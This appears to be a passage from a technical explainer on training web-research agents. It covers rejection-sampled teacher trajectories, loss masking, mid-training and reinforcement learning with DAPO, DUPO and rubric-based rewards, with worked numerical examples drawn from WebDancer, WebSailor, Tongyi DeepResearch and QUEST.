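Fine-tuning needs trajectories as well as questions, so the open projects give each question to a teacher model with search tools and let it try several times. They keep only the attempts that pass a set of checks, which is called rejection sampling. A student model then trains on these attempts.

### WebDancer's five attempts

Wu and colleagues started from their roughly 100,000 questions and allowed up to five attempts at each. Two teacher models each produced a separate set of trajectories. GPT-4o, a general chat model from OpenAI, followed a standard ReAct prompt and wrote a short thought before each action. QwQ-Plus, from Alibaba, is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and its thoughts are much longer.

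QwQ-Plus was not trained with its own earlier reasoning as input, so at each step Wu and colleagues gave it only the past actions and results. They saved every thought and put it back into the finished trajectory. The student model therefore learns from a fuller history than QwQ-Plus had. At step 4, for example, the student's input includes the thoughts from steps 1 to 3, which QwQ-Plus was not given.

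Each attempt then goes through three filters.

1. Format: the trajectory has to follow the ReAct pattern, which models sometimes lose when the record gets long.
2. Correctness: GPT-4o judges whether the final answer matches the reference.
3. Quality: rules remove invented content and heavy repetition, so no sequence of ten tokens may occur more than four times. A language model then checks that the steps are not redundant, serve the goal and follow logically.

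As printed, the quality rules also remove trajectories with more than two actions. That cannot be right, because the GPT-4o trajectories that passed them average 4.56 actions.

The table illustrates this with invented attempts at the question about the designer of the off-grid solar refrigerator. The correct answer is the Atari 130XE.

| Attempt | What the teacher did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote a search call with a bracket missing | Rejected for format |
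| 2 | Settled on a different refrigerator and answered "Commodore 64" | Rejected as incorrect |
| 3 | Reached the Atari 130XE, but copied the same sentence into six thoughts | Rejected for repetition |
| 4 | Guessed the designer's name at the first step and never checked it, but answered correctly | Rejected for poor reasoning |
| 5 | Found the refrigerator, the designer and the blog post in turn, and answered correctly | Kept |

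Wu and colleagues collected 7,678 trajectories with short reasoning, averaging 510 tokens per thought, and 6,550 with long reasoning, averaging 1,599. Even if every trajectory came from a different question, at least 85 percent of the questions contributed nothing to fine-tuning. They kept those questions for reinforcement learning.

Rejection sampling also changes the mix of questions, because a question the teacher nearly always solves can supply many examples and one it never solves supplies none. OpenResearcher's teacher made 16 attempts at each of about 6,000 questions, and 56.7 percent of the attempts succeeded. If every question had offered that same chance, the teacher would have solved practically all of them at least once, but it solved only 79.2 percent. More than a fifth of the questions had a success rate near zero. About 30 percent had a rate near 100 percent, and these must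 have supplied about half of all the correct trajectories.

### WebSailor's rewritten thoughts

Li and colleagues, the WebSailor group, used open reasoning models such as QwQ-32B as teachers but did not want their students to copy the teachers' thoughts. They give two reasons. First, these models reason in a wordy, mannered style, and a student that imitates it may not develop search strategies of its own. Second, the thoughts are long. If each ran to 1,599 tokens, as in WebDancer's long set, twenty steps of thinking would fill about 32,000 tokens, not counting search results.

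They therefore kept the teacher's actions and the results, threw away the thoughts, and had a second model write new ones. For each step t, the second model receives the history so far (with the thoughts it has already rewritten), the action a_t that the teacher took, and the observation o_t that came back. It then writes a brief reason for the action:

τ̂_t ~ π*(τ | H_{t−1}, a_t, o_t),

where π* is the second model and the hat marks a rewritten thought. In the bridge example from the first section, the teacher visits the county archive because two snippets give different years. It might have spent several hundred words on this decision. The rewritten thought could be a single sentence, such as "The dates conflict, so the archive's original record should settle it."

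Including o_t on the right-hand side of the formula is a weakness, because it gives the second model the contents of the archive page before that model explains why the agent should visit it. The explanation could be "The archive will show that the bridge was finished in 1931 but opened in 1932", which uses information the agent would not yet have. A student trained on many such thoughts could learn to state a finding before looking for it. The instruction to write a short, logical justification makes this less likely, but leaving o_t out of the input would remove the risk.

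WebSailor's filters also differ from WebDancer's. Li and colleagues kept a trajectory only if it had a correct answer, was under 32,000 tokens long and contained more than five tool calls. Just over 2,000 examples passed. Few of WebDancer's much shorter searches would have passed.

The minimum number of calls gives the student practice at long searches. It may also explain why WebSailor often makes several tool calls on questions that look simple. Li and colleagues call this "over-thinking", though in many cases the agent was checking a first finding against another source.

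The upper limit on length has a clearer drawback. Many of WebSailor's failures came from running out of context, and Li and colleagues accept that training only on shorter trajectories may have limited what it can do. Cutting long trajectories off at the limit would probably be worse than excluding them. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out machine-learning research, about 35 percent of raw trajectories exceeded 32,768 tokens. Training a small Qwen model on only the complete trajectories consistently beat training on a larger set that included truncated ones. QUEST avoids both by dividing each long trajectory into sessions, each covering the work between two points at which the harness condenses the history into a summary. The student therefore trains on the same amount of text that it will have in context when it runs, and Xie and colleagues could use trajectories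 of more than 200,000 tokens.

### An open agent as teacher

The choice of teacher has changed over time. WebDancer relied partly on GPT-4o. *OffSeeker* (2026), which describes another research agent, used proprietary models on the live web and added a small number of other tasks so the student would not lose skills such as running code. QUEST used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent.

| Project | Teacher | Rule for keeping a trajectory | Trajectories kept |
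|---|---|---|---|
| WebDancer | GPT-4o and QwQ-Plus | Valid format, correct, good quality | 14,228 |
| WebSailor | Open reasoning models such as QwQ-32B | Correct, under 32,000 tokens, more than five calls | Just over 2,000 |
| OffSeeker | Proprietary models | No tool errors, valid format, correct, good quality | 33,000 |
| OpenResearcher | GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI | Valid format, within length limit, correct | About 55,000 |
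| QUEST | Tongyi DeepResearch | Score at or above a threshold | 23,920 |

QUEST's tasks come with rubric trees, so Xie and colleagues could filter examples by score. To be kept, an example with checkable answers needs a perfect score of 1. A report needs at least 0.475, which means its marks must reach about 90 percent of the reference report's. An earlier version of the scoring recorded only a win, tie or loss against the reference, but the judge marked nearly every report as a loss, so the results couldn't be used for filtering.

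The teacher attempts each task five times. If an attempt at a checkable task falls short, Xie and colleagues add the detailed scoring result to the prompt as a hint and let the teacher try up to three more times. The hints keep tasks that would otherwise drop out, but a hinted solution is a less faithful example of research because the student must work without hints. The process produced 19,435 trajectories from 5,070 checkable tasks and 4,485 from 1,958 report tasks. Divided into sessions, these make 51,764 training examples.

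An open teacher makes the recipe easier to repeat, but QUEST still depends on proprietary models. GPT-5.2 polishes the teacher's reports, and GPT-5-mini adds the citations, summarises pages and condenses the history.

On BrowseComp-Plus, OpenResearcher's base model scored 20.8 percent and its teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 62.2 percent with the same three tools. Fine-tuning raised the student's score to 54.8 percent, closing about four-fifths of the gap even though the student is much smaller than the teacher. A student can also outscore its teacher, as QUEST-30B did on two tests, partly because rejection sampling leaves it only the teacher's best attempts to copy.

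Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned much smaller Qwen models on the same examples. Even a model with two billion parameters did well on GAIA, but it fell far behind on the tests that require a long report.

### The loss and its mask

Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the student gives low probability to the text in the examples. Write a trajectory as a sequence of tokens x_1, x_2, …, x_n that follows the question and instructions c. Let m_i be 1 if token i belongs to a thought or an action and 0 if it belongs to an observation. In this notation, the loss that Wu and colleagues use is

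L = −(1 / Σ m_i) · Σ m_i · log π_θ(x_i | c, x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

A token that the student predicts with certainty adds nothing, since log 1 = 0, while a token to which it gives a probability of one half adds 0.69. The mask m_i removes every observation token from both sums.

The last part of the bridge example has five segments. The token counts and losses below are invented.

| Segment | Text | Mask | Tokens | Average loss per token |
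|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | The dates conflict, so the archive should settle it. | 1 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Action | Visit: the archive's page | 1 | 15 | 0.2 |
| Observation | Summary: finished in November 1931, opened to traffic in March 1932 | 0 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Thought | The question asks about traffic, so the later date counts. | 1 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Answer | 1932 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

With the mask, the total is 10 + 3 + 8 + 1 = 22 over 60 tokens, so the loss is about 0.37. Without it, the archive summary would add 120 to the total and 60 to the token count, so the loss would be 142 / 120, or about 1.18. About 85 percent of the total would then come from the summary.

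The mask is needed mainly because search results are long and hard to predict, so without it much of the training would go into guessing what web pages contain. Wu and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that masking generally improves performance and robustness. They also found that models trained on long reasoning sometimes made up a tool's result and answered from that. Masking should discourage this, since a student model trained to write observations would presumably do it more often.

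The mask only excludes the observations from the training loss. They stay in the student's input, and in the example the second thought depends on the dates in the archive summary.

Masking can also keep bad steps out of training. *Iris* (2026) trains a search agent in alternating rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its filter first keeps correct trajectories with at least a set number of tool calls. It then masks individual poor turns, such as a redundant search, a call to a tool that does not exist, or a thought that does not match the action after it. At most 10 percent of the turns in any trajectory can be masked. The student can therefore learn from a good search without learning a careless step in it.

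### Short and long reasoning

Wu and colleagues trained three students on each of their two sets and tested them on GAIA's 103 questions, with three attempts per question. The students were two ordinary chat models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B, and one reasoning model, QwQ-32B. Alongside Pass@3, the paper reports Cons@3, the average accuracy over the three attempts. An invalid output is an attempt that breaks down, often because the model repeats itself until it overruns its context window.

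| Student | Reasoning | Pass@3 | Cons@3 | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Short | 33.98 | 22.33 | 0.65% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Long | 35.92 | 21.00 | 21.36% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Short | 42.72 | 24.33 | 4.20% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Long | 45.63 | 30.00 | 13.59% |
| QwQ-32B | Short | 44.66 | 28.33 | 0.97% |
| QwQ-32B | Long | 58.25 | 39.66 | 13.27% |

Long reasoning helped the reasoning model, QwQ-32B, most. It solved 14 more questions in at least one of three attempts (Pass@3), and its average accuracy rose by 11 points. The smallest model barely benefited. It solved two more questions by Pass@3, but its average accuracy fell slightly and 21 percent of its 309 attempts were invalid. The larger Qwen model fell in between, with a clear gain in average accuracy but nearly 14 percent of attempts invalid.

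Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning habits do not transfer easily from a strong reasoning model to a small chat model. They used the short set for both Qwen models in their main results and the long set for QwQ-32B. Mixing the two sets brought no significant improvement.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of thought length, because the two sets have different teachers and the long-thought trajectories contain only about half as many actions. QwQ-32B may also have learned the style of QwQ-Plus, the long set's teacher, more easily because the two models come from the same family. WebSailor's recipe, which pairs a reasoning model's actions with short rewritten thoughts, would separate some of these factors if Li and colleagues had not also changed the questions and the filters.

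### Whether the trajectories need to be correct

All the recipes in the table of teachers keep only trajectories that reach the right answer or, for QUEST, a high enough score. The rule seems obvious, since a student ought not to learn from failure, and it discards a large share of the tool calls. In OpenResearcher's data, 43.3 percent of attempts failed. These used 71.7 tool calls on average, compared with 38.4 for successful attempts, so the filter throws away the results of almost three-fifths of all tool calls.

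Li and colleagues tested the rule by fine-tuning the same base model three times with the same settings, once on only correct trajectories, once on only incorrect ones, and once on a mixture. They evaluated each resulting model on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus.

| Training set | Score on BrowseComp-Plus | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 54.81 | 455 |
| Incorrect only | 55.06 | 457 |
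| Mixed | 54.46 | 452 |

The best and worst scores differ by five questions out of 830. On a test of that size, chance alone shifts a score by about 1.7 points in either direction, so Li and colleagues rightly decline to rank the three. It is still surprising that a student trained only on failures improved on the base model by about 34 points.

They suggest that failed attempts still demonstrate how to structure a search, in what order to use the tools, how to inspect evidence and when to stop. This is plausible because the loss function averages over tokens, and an attempt with 70 tool calls consists almost entirely of searches and thoughts. The wrong answer at the end is only a few words, so it has very little influence on the parameters. A poor line of search does take up many tokens, but it can still be useful training data if fine-tuning largely teaches the format and rhythm of a long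 search.

The test covers only one kind of failure. Before sorting the trajectories by correctness, Li and colleagues removed those that ran too long, contained malformed tool calls or never reached a conclusive answer. The "incorrect" set therefore contains only well-formed attempts whose final answers were marked wrong. Some of those answers may be correct, since machine-generated questions can have faulty reference answers.

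The sets also differ in difficulty and length. Failed attempts come mostly from hard questions and run nearly twice as long as successful ones, so the student trained only on incorrect attempts practised longer searches on harder questions, which might have made up for learning from worse decisions. A cleaner test would pair a correct and an incorrect attempt at each question and give every student the same number of examples. The result also comes from only one teacher, one base model and one test, and both the training and the test used stored pages.

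OpenResearcher's prompt tells the teacher to state its confidence with every answer, so the incorrect-only student was trained on wrong answers paired with the teacher's stated confidence. That student could end up as accurate as the others but less able to tell when it is wrong, and a test that counts only correct answers wouldn't detect the difference.

Evidence from related tasks is mixed. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) concerns agents that train other models. A student trained on trajectories chosen for good conduct scored 30.66 overall, while one trained on trajectories chosen for good outcomes scored 26.13. The outcome-trained student improved results in eight of the twelve settings, against seven for the other, but it failed to complete any training run in two settings, whereas the conduct-trained student completed at least one in all twelve.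 *ML-AutoResearch*, however, found that a smaller set of high-performing trajectories worked better than a larger, noisier one.

For web research, the evidence suggests that checking format, length and conduct may matter more than checking the final answer. This is not enough reason to drop the correctness filter altogether, but the filter looks wasteful, particularly for a group that pays for every search.

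### Mid-training

Tongyi DeepResearch and QUEST both add mid-training before fine-tuning. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* explains that a general model learns from ordinary web text and then from examples of following instructions, neither of which contains much research or tool use. Fine-tuning must then teach new abilities and the desired behaviour at the same time, and the report argues that these goals can conflict. Mid-training teaches the abilities first, through plain next-token prediction.

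Tongyi DeepResearch's material follows the stages of a research task. The team generated it with language models, largely without using the live web.

- Questions: a store of facts about people, places and other entities supplies questions that require several steps or a calculation.
- Planning: a model breaks the question into parts and predicts the first action. Because the team knows which facts went into the question, it can reject plans that miss them.
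- Reasoning: a model receives the question with the facts it depends on and writes out how they lead to the answer. The team filters these texts by length and by whether their answers are consistent.
- Decisions: for each step in an existing trajectory, a model explores other actions that the agent could have taken. The training text then presents the step as a choice among them, and the original action remains the one chosen.

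The team also adds examples of tool use in simulated environments. Training starts with texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then moves to a limit of 128,000 tokens, when long agent records are added. Both phases include a small share of ordinary text so that the model keeps its general abilities. The team then fine-tunes the model on trajectories from strong open models, some with the full ReAct history and others with a running summary instead.

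The method comes from *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), which presents an agent called AgentFounder-30B. The agent scored 39.9 percent on BrowseComp and 72.8 percent on GAIA. Its average score across ten tests rose steadily as the researchers added training data.

QUEST's mid-training is simpler and reuses outputs from the other stages. In one task, the model reads a long research history and writes a structured summary of what is established, doubtful or still to check. In the other, it receives the raw code of a web page and a goal, and extracts the relevant information. GPT-5-mini had already written both kinds of output while the teacher was working, so Xie and colleagues used them as training targets. They had 309,346 examples of the first task and 1,052,663 of the second. Mid-training took about five days on 32 processors, compared with one day for fine-tuning.

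In QUEST's standard set-up, GPT-5-mini rather than the finished agent still reads the pages and condenses the history. Training the agent on these two tasks can therefore help only indirectly, perhaps by giving it practice at finding what matters in long, untidy text.

Xie and colleagues measured the effect of each stage by comparing four versions of QUEST-35B, all with the same tools and method of condensing the history. The tests included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

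| Version | Change from the version before |
|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) | None |
| Fine-tuning only | Better on every checkable test except BrowseComp-Plus, but worse on reports |
| Mid-training, then fine-tuning | Better overall |
| Mid-training, fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Much better on reports, but slightly worse on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam |

Fine-tuning thus made the model better at searching and worse at writing reports, even though nearly a fifth of its training trajectories came from report tasks. Mid-training helped across the range of tasks. The smaller changes are uncertain because Xie and colleagues ran several of the tests on samples of 130 questions, where chance can easily shift a score by four points.

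Xie and colleagues also tried and dropped two mid-training tasks. In the first, the model had to find the faults in a given answer. This brought only marginal gains, and they think the model could catch only superficial errors because it had no outside evidence to check against. In the second, the model had to predict a summary of the search results, which is close to what the mask in fine-tuning prevents. This task improved performance when used alone, especially on search-heavy tests such as BrowseComp, but lowered overall results when combined with the other two tasks. Learning to predict observations may therefore have some value when the text is a short summary and the training happens in a separate stage.

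According to AlphaNeural's *QUEST 4B*, a copy of the model's documentation, the developers released the versions of QUEST-35B separately, so other groups can repeat the comparison. In line with the table, they recommend the version without reinforcement learning for checkable tests that need heavy reasoning, and the version with it for a mixture of checkable tasks and reports, according to another copy, FriendliAI's *QUEST 9B*.

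## Reinforcement learning on research questions

Wu and colleagues trained WebDancer with reinforcement learning on questions left over from fine-tuning. They had tens of thousands of these but could use only about 5,000, because each attempt involves many tool calls and long runs become unstable.

### One training step

WebDancer uses DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), an algorithm that Qiying Yu and colleagues published in March 2025.

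1. The model attempts each question in a batch 16 times. Its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, is 1.0 rather than the 0.6 used in testing, so the attempts differ more.
2. Each attempt receives a reward.
3. The reward is compared with the others for the same question, which gives the attempt's advantage.
4. The update makes the model's text more probable in attempts with a positive advantage and less probable in the rest.

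The reward in Wu and colleagues' version is

R = 0.1 · format + 0.9 · answer,

where both scores are either 0 or 1. The format score is 1 only if the whole attempt follows the ReAct pattern and every tool call is valid. It has a small weight because fine-tuning has already taught the format. A judge model decides the answer score. The same judge grades the finished agent, so some of the improvement in test scores could come from learning what that judge accepts.

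The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R).

If all 16 attempts at the question about the solar refrigerator are well formed and four of them end in the correct answer, the Atari 130XE, those four each receive a reward of 1.0 and the other twelve each receive 0.1.

- The mean is (4 × 1.0 + 12 × 0.1) / 16 = 0.325.
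- The standard deviation is 0.39.
- A correct attempt has an advantage of (1.0 − 0.325) / 0.39 = +1.73.
- A wrong attempt has an advantage of (0.1 − 0.325) / 0.39 = −0.58.

Here a plain reward of 1 or 0 would give the same advantages, because the format reward changes them only when some attempts break the format. If one of the twelve wrong attempts also contained an invalid tool call, its reward would be 0 and its advantage −0.81, while the other eleven would each have an advantage of −0.56.

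The update then maximises the DAPO objective. For G attempts at one question, where attempt i contains n_i tokens that the model wrote itself, it is

J(θ) = (1 / Σ n_i) · Σ_i Σ_t min( r_{i,t} · A_i, clip(r_{i,t}, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A_i ),

on condition that at least one attempt is correct and at least one is wrong. The ratio r_{i,t} is the probability that the updated model gives to token t, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it made the attempt. The clip function holds this ratio between a lower and an upper limit.

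Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.28, and the model gave a probability of 0.30 to the first word of a good search query. In a correct attempt, raising that probability to 0.33 raises the token's term from 1.73 to 1.90. The term stops growing when the probability reaches 0.384, where the ratio of new to old probability is 1.28. In a wrong attempt, the term grows as the probability falls, but stops growing at 0.24. These limits stop one batch of 16 attempts from changing the model too much. "Decoupled" means that the upper and lower limits can differ. A higher upper limit encourages exploration by giving unlikely actions more room to become common.

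As in fine-tuning, the sums leave out search results and page summaries.

The objective averages over tokens, so an attempt in which the model writes 20,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one with the same advantage in which it writes 2,000. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025), which trained a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model to use search, found that normalising for length was important in preventing degenerate sequences of tool calls.

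Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the update also reinforces the wrong turns in a successful attempt. *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the agent stop and ask for feedback, which the same model writes in the role of a critic. If attempts at a question succeed more often with feedback than without, the update lowers the advantage of the text before the request and raises that of the text after it. With an adjustment of 0.3, a successful attempt with an advantage of 1.73 would have 1.43 before the request and 2.03 after it.

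### Questions that teach nothing

If all 16 attempts at a question are correct and well formed, each earns a reward of 1.0. Every reward minus the mean is then zero, and so is the standard deviation, so the formula gives 0/0. The same happens if all 16 are wrong but well formed, because each earns 0.1.

If each of the model's 16 attempts succeeds independently with probability p, all 16 have the same outcome with probability p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶.

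| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that all 16 attempts have the same outcome |
|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 25% | 1% |
| 50% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 44% |

DAPO discards these questions and draws new ones until the batch is full, which is the "dynamic sampling" in its name. This slows training for a web agent because each new question requires its own searches and page visits. If 24 of the 64 questions in a batch are useless, the model must attempt 24 new ones, and if nine of those are useless, it needs another round.

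In WebSailor, Li and colleagues avoid the extra rounds with DUPO (Duplicating Sampling Policy Optimization). Before training, they remove any question that the model answers correctly in all eight attempts. During training, they drop questions whose attempts all get the same result and replace them with copies of randomly chosen questions from the rest of the batch. In the example, 24 copies would join the 40 useful questions. The rest of the objective and the split between format and answer rewards are the same as WebDancer's.

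Li and colleagues report that this makes training about two to three times faster than DAPO's sampling. The copies contain no new information, though, and a copied question counts twice in the update. The copies may also include ambiguous questions that the filter lets through.

Even with DUPO, Li and colleagues stopped after 50 training steps. They attribute this limit mainly to their synchronous system, in which each step waits for every attempt in the batch to finish. Training WebDancer was similarly demanding, since 16 attempts at each of 5,000 questions make 80,000 research runs.

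Later projects let the parts of the process overlap. The Tongyi DeepResearch Team runs the model and its tools on separate servers, so each attempt can run at its own speed. The QUEST group (Xie and colleagues) also had to speed up the grading, because scoring one answer against a rubric tree took about four minutes on average and sometimes as long as 30. Their system updates the model as soon as enough scored attempts arrive and uses late scores in a later update. In *RubricSearch* (2026), which concerns agents that search with images as well as text, a nine-billion-parameter model completed 150 updates in under 20 hours on one server with eight processors. Its attempts are short, at most ten turns each.

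### Rewards with partial credit

A reward based on one short answer treats an attempt that found four of five facts the same as one that found none. QUEST's rubric trees allow a finer reward:

R = 0.75 · rubric + 0.25 · fact · rubric.

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. For a task with checkable answers, "rubric" is the score at the root of the tree. To compute "fact", a program extracts each claim in the answer with the page it cites. GPT-5-mini then reads the page and labels the citation supported, unsupported or unknown. The score is the fraction of citations labeled supported, excluding the unknown ones.

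Take the task on US telecommunications rules, where an agent gets two of the three groups right, so its rubric score is 0.67. Suppose it cites ten pages, and the labels are six supported, two unsupported and two unknown. Its fact score is 6/8 = 0.75, and

R = 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50 + 0.125 = 0.625.

If every citation had been supported, the reward would have been 0.67, and with no citations it would have been 0.50. Citations can therefore change the reward by at most a quarter, and they add nothing when the rubric score is zero. This stops an agent from being rewarded for well-sourced facts that do not answer the question. The reward is too lenient on unknown citations, because an answer with one supported citation and nine that GPT-5-mini could not judge gets a full fact score.

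Partial credit also makes more questions useful for training. Suppose four attempts at the telecommunications task score 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, all without citations. An all-or-nothing reward would count all four as failures, and the question would contribute nothing to the update. With QUEST's reward, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so the update can favour the best attempt. This matters for QUEST because its 864 checkable reinforcement-learning tasks are ones that the teacher model never solved. Another 269 tasks ask for reports.

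Reports were harder to reward. Xie and colleagues first had a judge score each criterion separately as 0, 0.5 or 1, but about half of the reports scored near the maximum. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of outputs labelled better and worse, but it was unstable and prone to overfitting. They attribute this to how much two reports can differ in coverage, organisation and use of evidence. They settled on comparing each report with a reference report, and for reinforcement learning they convert the resulting score into discrete steps.

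| Score against the reference report | Rubric reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1.0 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | 0 |

A report with a score of 0.44, for example, gets a rubric reward of 0.25. Small differences in the judge's marks often have no effect on the reward, but a small difference that crosses a boundary changes it a lot. The steps are also narrow. With a reference score of 0.75, a report needs 0.55 to get any reward and 0.75 to get the full reward.

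When a long attempt spans several sessions, they all receive the same reward and advantage, and the attempt counts only once toward the group's mean and standard deviation.

### Tongyi DeepResearch's changes

*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* describes a similar objective with a simpler reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The objective has no format reward because the fine-tuned model already follows the format. It also does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the mean. The table compares the two versions for 16 well-formed attempts.

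| Correct attempts | WebDancer: correct | WebDancer: wrong | Tongyi DeepResearch: correct | Tongyi DeepResearch: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.06 | −0.94 |

In a group of 16 attempts, WebDancer's formula gives a lone success more than twice the weight of each success in a group with four, while Tongyi DeepResearch's gives it only a quarter more. This matters when the lone success is a lucky guess or a judging error, because WebDancer's division by the standard deviation magnifies the mistake. Tongyi DeepResearch also uses a leave-one-out method, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. With four correct attempts out of 16, the advantage is +0.80 for each correct attempt and −0.27 for each incorrect one.

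The team found that learning from every failed attempt made training unstable and could eventually cause the policy to collapse. It therefore leaves some failures out of the update, such as attempts that hit the length limit before giving an answer. These attempts are long, so they would strongly influence an objective that averages over tokens, and much of their text may be sensible searching.

Training collapse remains a practical problem. In *OPDSearch+* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model first learned from a larger teacher and then through reinforcement learning, with the same 0.9 and 0.1 split as WebDancer. The researchers ran the reinforcement learning stage until training collapsed, then stopped.

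The Tongyi DeepResearch Team also changes the questions as the model improves. It first has the fine-tuned model attempt every question several times and keeps those the model gets right only some of the time. During training, a separate process uses newer versions of the model to search the full collection for questions that were once too hard but that the model now sometimes solves. When progress stalls, or after a set number of steps, these replace the questions that the model has mastered. WebSailor's filter, by comparison, runs once and removes only questions that are too easy.

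The team concludes that good questions and a stable environment matter more than the choice of algorithm. Its evidence is a smoothly rising reward curve and a similar curve from a simulated environment, but it did not compare several algorithms directly. The conclusion is plausible because the algorithms in this section are similar, differing mainly in how they handle uninformative or misleading attempts.

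One experiment does vary a training setting, the context limit. The team trained models with limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens, all on questions chosen with the 64,000-token model. All three improved, and the 64,000-token model earned the highest reward. Over time, its responses grew longer, those of the 48,000-token model stayed about the same length, and those of the 32,000-token model became shorter. The team thinks the 32,000-token model learned to search more concisely because attempts that exceeded its limit earned nothing. Reinforcement learning can therefore lengthen or shorten an agent's searches, depending on which attempts can succeed.

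As a last step, the team averages the parameters of several model versions that have different strengths. The published scores therefore reflect this merging as well as the reinforcement learning.

### What reinforcement learning added

The clearest effect of reinforcement learning is that the model more reliably answers questions it could already sometimes solve. Wu and colleagues report that their ordinary chat models scored about as well in one attempt after reinforcement learning as in the best of three before it. The table compares their GAIA figures. The second column gives the original model's score in a ReAct loop, and the next two give the model's results after fine-tuning only.

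| Model | Untrained, Pass@1 | Fine-tuned, average of three attempts | Fine-tuned, Pass@3 | Finished WebDancer, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 18.4 | 22.3 | 34.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 31.0 | 24.3 | 42.7 | 40.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 37.8 | 39.7 | 58.3 | 51.5 |

If these figures are comparable, fine-tuning did little for average accuracy and even lowered the larger Qwen model's score, while most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. This fits the algorithm, which can only reinforce successes that the model already produces now and then. The model can learn a lot from a question it solves one time in three, but nothing from one it never solves.

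Wu and colleagues describe the gains for QwQ-32B, their reasoning model, as marginal, apart from better consistency. They suggest that very long attempts make the reward too sparse. However, their numbers suggest a larger gain. QwQ-32B averaged 39.7 percent after fine-tuning, and the finished agent scored 51.5 percent, a gain of about 12 questions out of 103. Its Pass@3 rose less, from 58.3 percent to 64.1 percent, assuming the 64.1 percent reported for their best model refers to QwQ-32B. A single run on GAIA can easily land five points above or below a model's true average, so luck may account for part of the gain but probably not all.

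Other results with the same base model support the claim better. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, reinforcement learning raised WebThinker, another agent built on QwQ-32B, from 44.7 to 48.5 percent on GAIA. SimpleDeepSearcher, which learned from demonstrations alone, scored 50.5 percent, one question behind WebDancer. Reinforcement learning may therefore have mattered less for QwQ-32B than the choice of demonstrations.

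Li and colleagues also found that Pass@1 rose proportionally much more than Pass@3. The largest gains were on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, where the gap between the two measures had been widest. They attribute this to long searches, in which a fine-tuned agent may find the right route on one attempt and miss it on the next.

Liu and colleagues measured how far the effects carry over to other questions. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and tested it on that set and six others. The questions are simple by BrowseComp's standards, and answers are graded by exact match.

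| Version | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average of the six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8 | 37.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 63.1 | 37.0 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 44.5 |
| The same, with feedback-based advantages | 84.0 | 47.3 |

Fine-tuning raised scores on the familiar type of question but not, on average, on the other six sets, where ordinary reinforcement learning added 7.5 points. However, the fine-tuning examples were unusual because each showed the model recovering from one of its own mistakes after feedback. Ordinary demonstrations might have helped more on the other sets.

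The balance was different for the first DR Tulu, which learned to write long reports with citations. According to *DR Tulu 8B*, Ai2's documentation for the model, the base model averaged 38.6 over seven scores with the same search tools. Fine-tuning raised this to 56.0 and reinforcement learning to 63.7, so fine-tuning supplied more than two-thirds of the gain. Reports have to follow many more conventions than short answers do, and demonstrations can teach those conventions directly.

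Reinforcement learning that improves one ability can also weaken another. Xie and colleagues suspect that training QUEST to write readable reports weakened the general reasoning that GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam require, which would explain its slightly lower scores on those two tests.

### Whether a cold start is essential

Both early Alibaba papers, WebDancer and WebSailor, say that an agent needs a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. As the table of success rates shows, a model that solves a question one time in 100 will fail all 16 attempts 85 percent of the time, so it will learn nothing from most of its practice. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can raise the success rate enough for training to compare successful attempts with failed ones.

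To test whether a model can learn to search without a cold start, Wu and colleagues trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning alone. Its Pass@3 on GAIA was 5 percent, about five of 103 questions, whereas the same model scored 37.8 percent in one attempt before this training. A lack of search skill cannot explain the result, because the model had that skill at the start. The training may have collapsed, or the required format may have differed from the one the untrained model used. A cold start might prevent either problem, but the result is weak evidence about whether a model can learn to search without one.

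In a more informative experiment, WebSailor's Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-32B with and without a cold start, then trained both versions with reinforcement learning. The model without a cold start improved more during reinforcement learning, since it started lower, but finished well below the other. The gap was much wider on BrowseComp than on easier tests. The cold-started model made many tool calls throughout, while the other made far fewer, though the number rose steadily. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can hardly discover long search strategies on its own. But if the number of calls was still rising when training stopped, a run of 50 steps may have been too short to tell.

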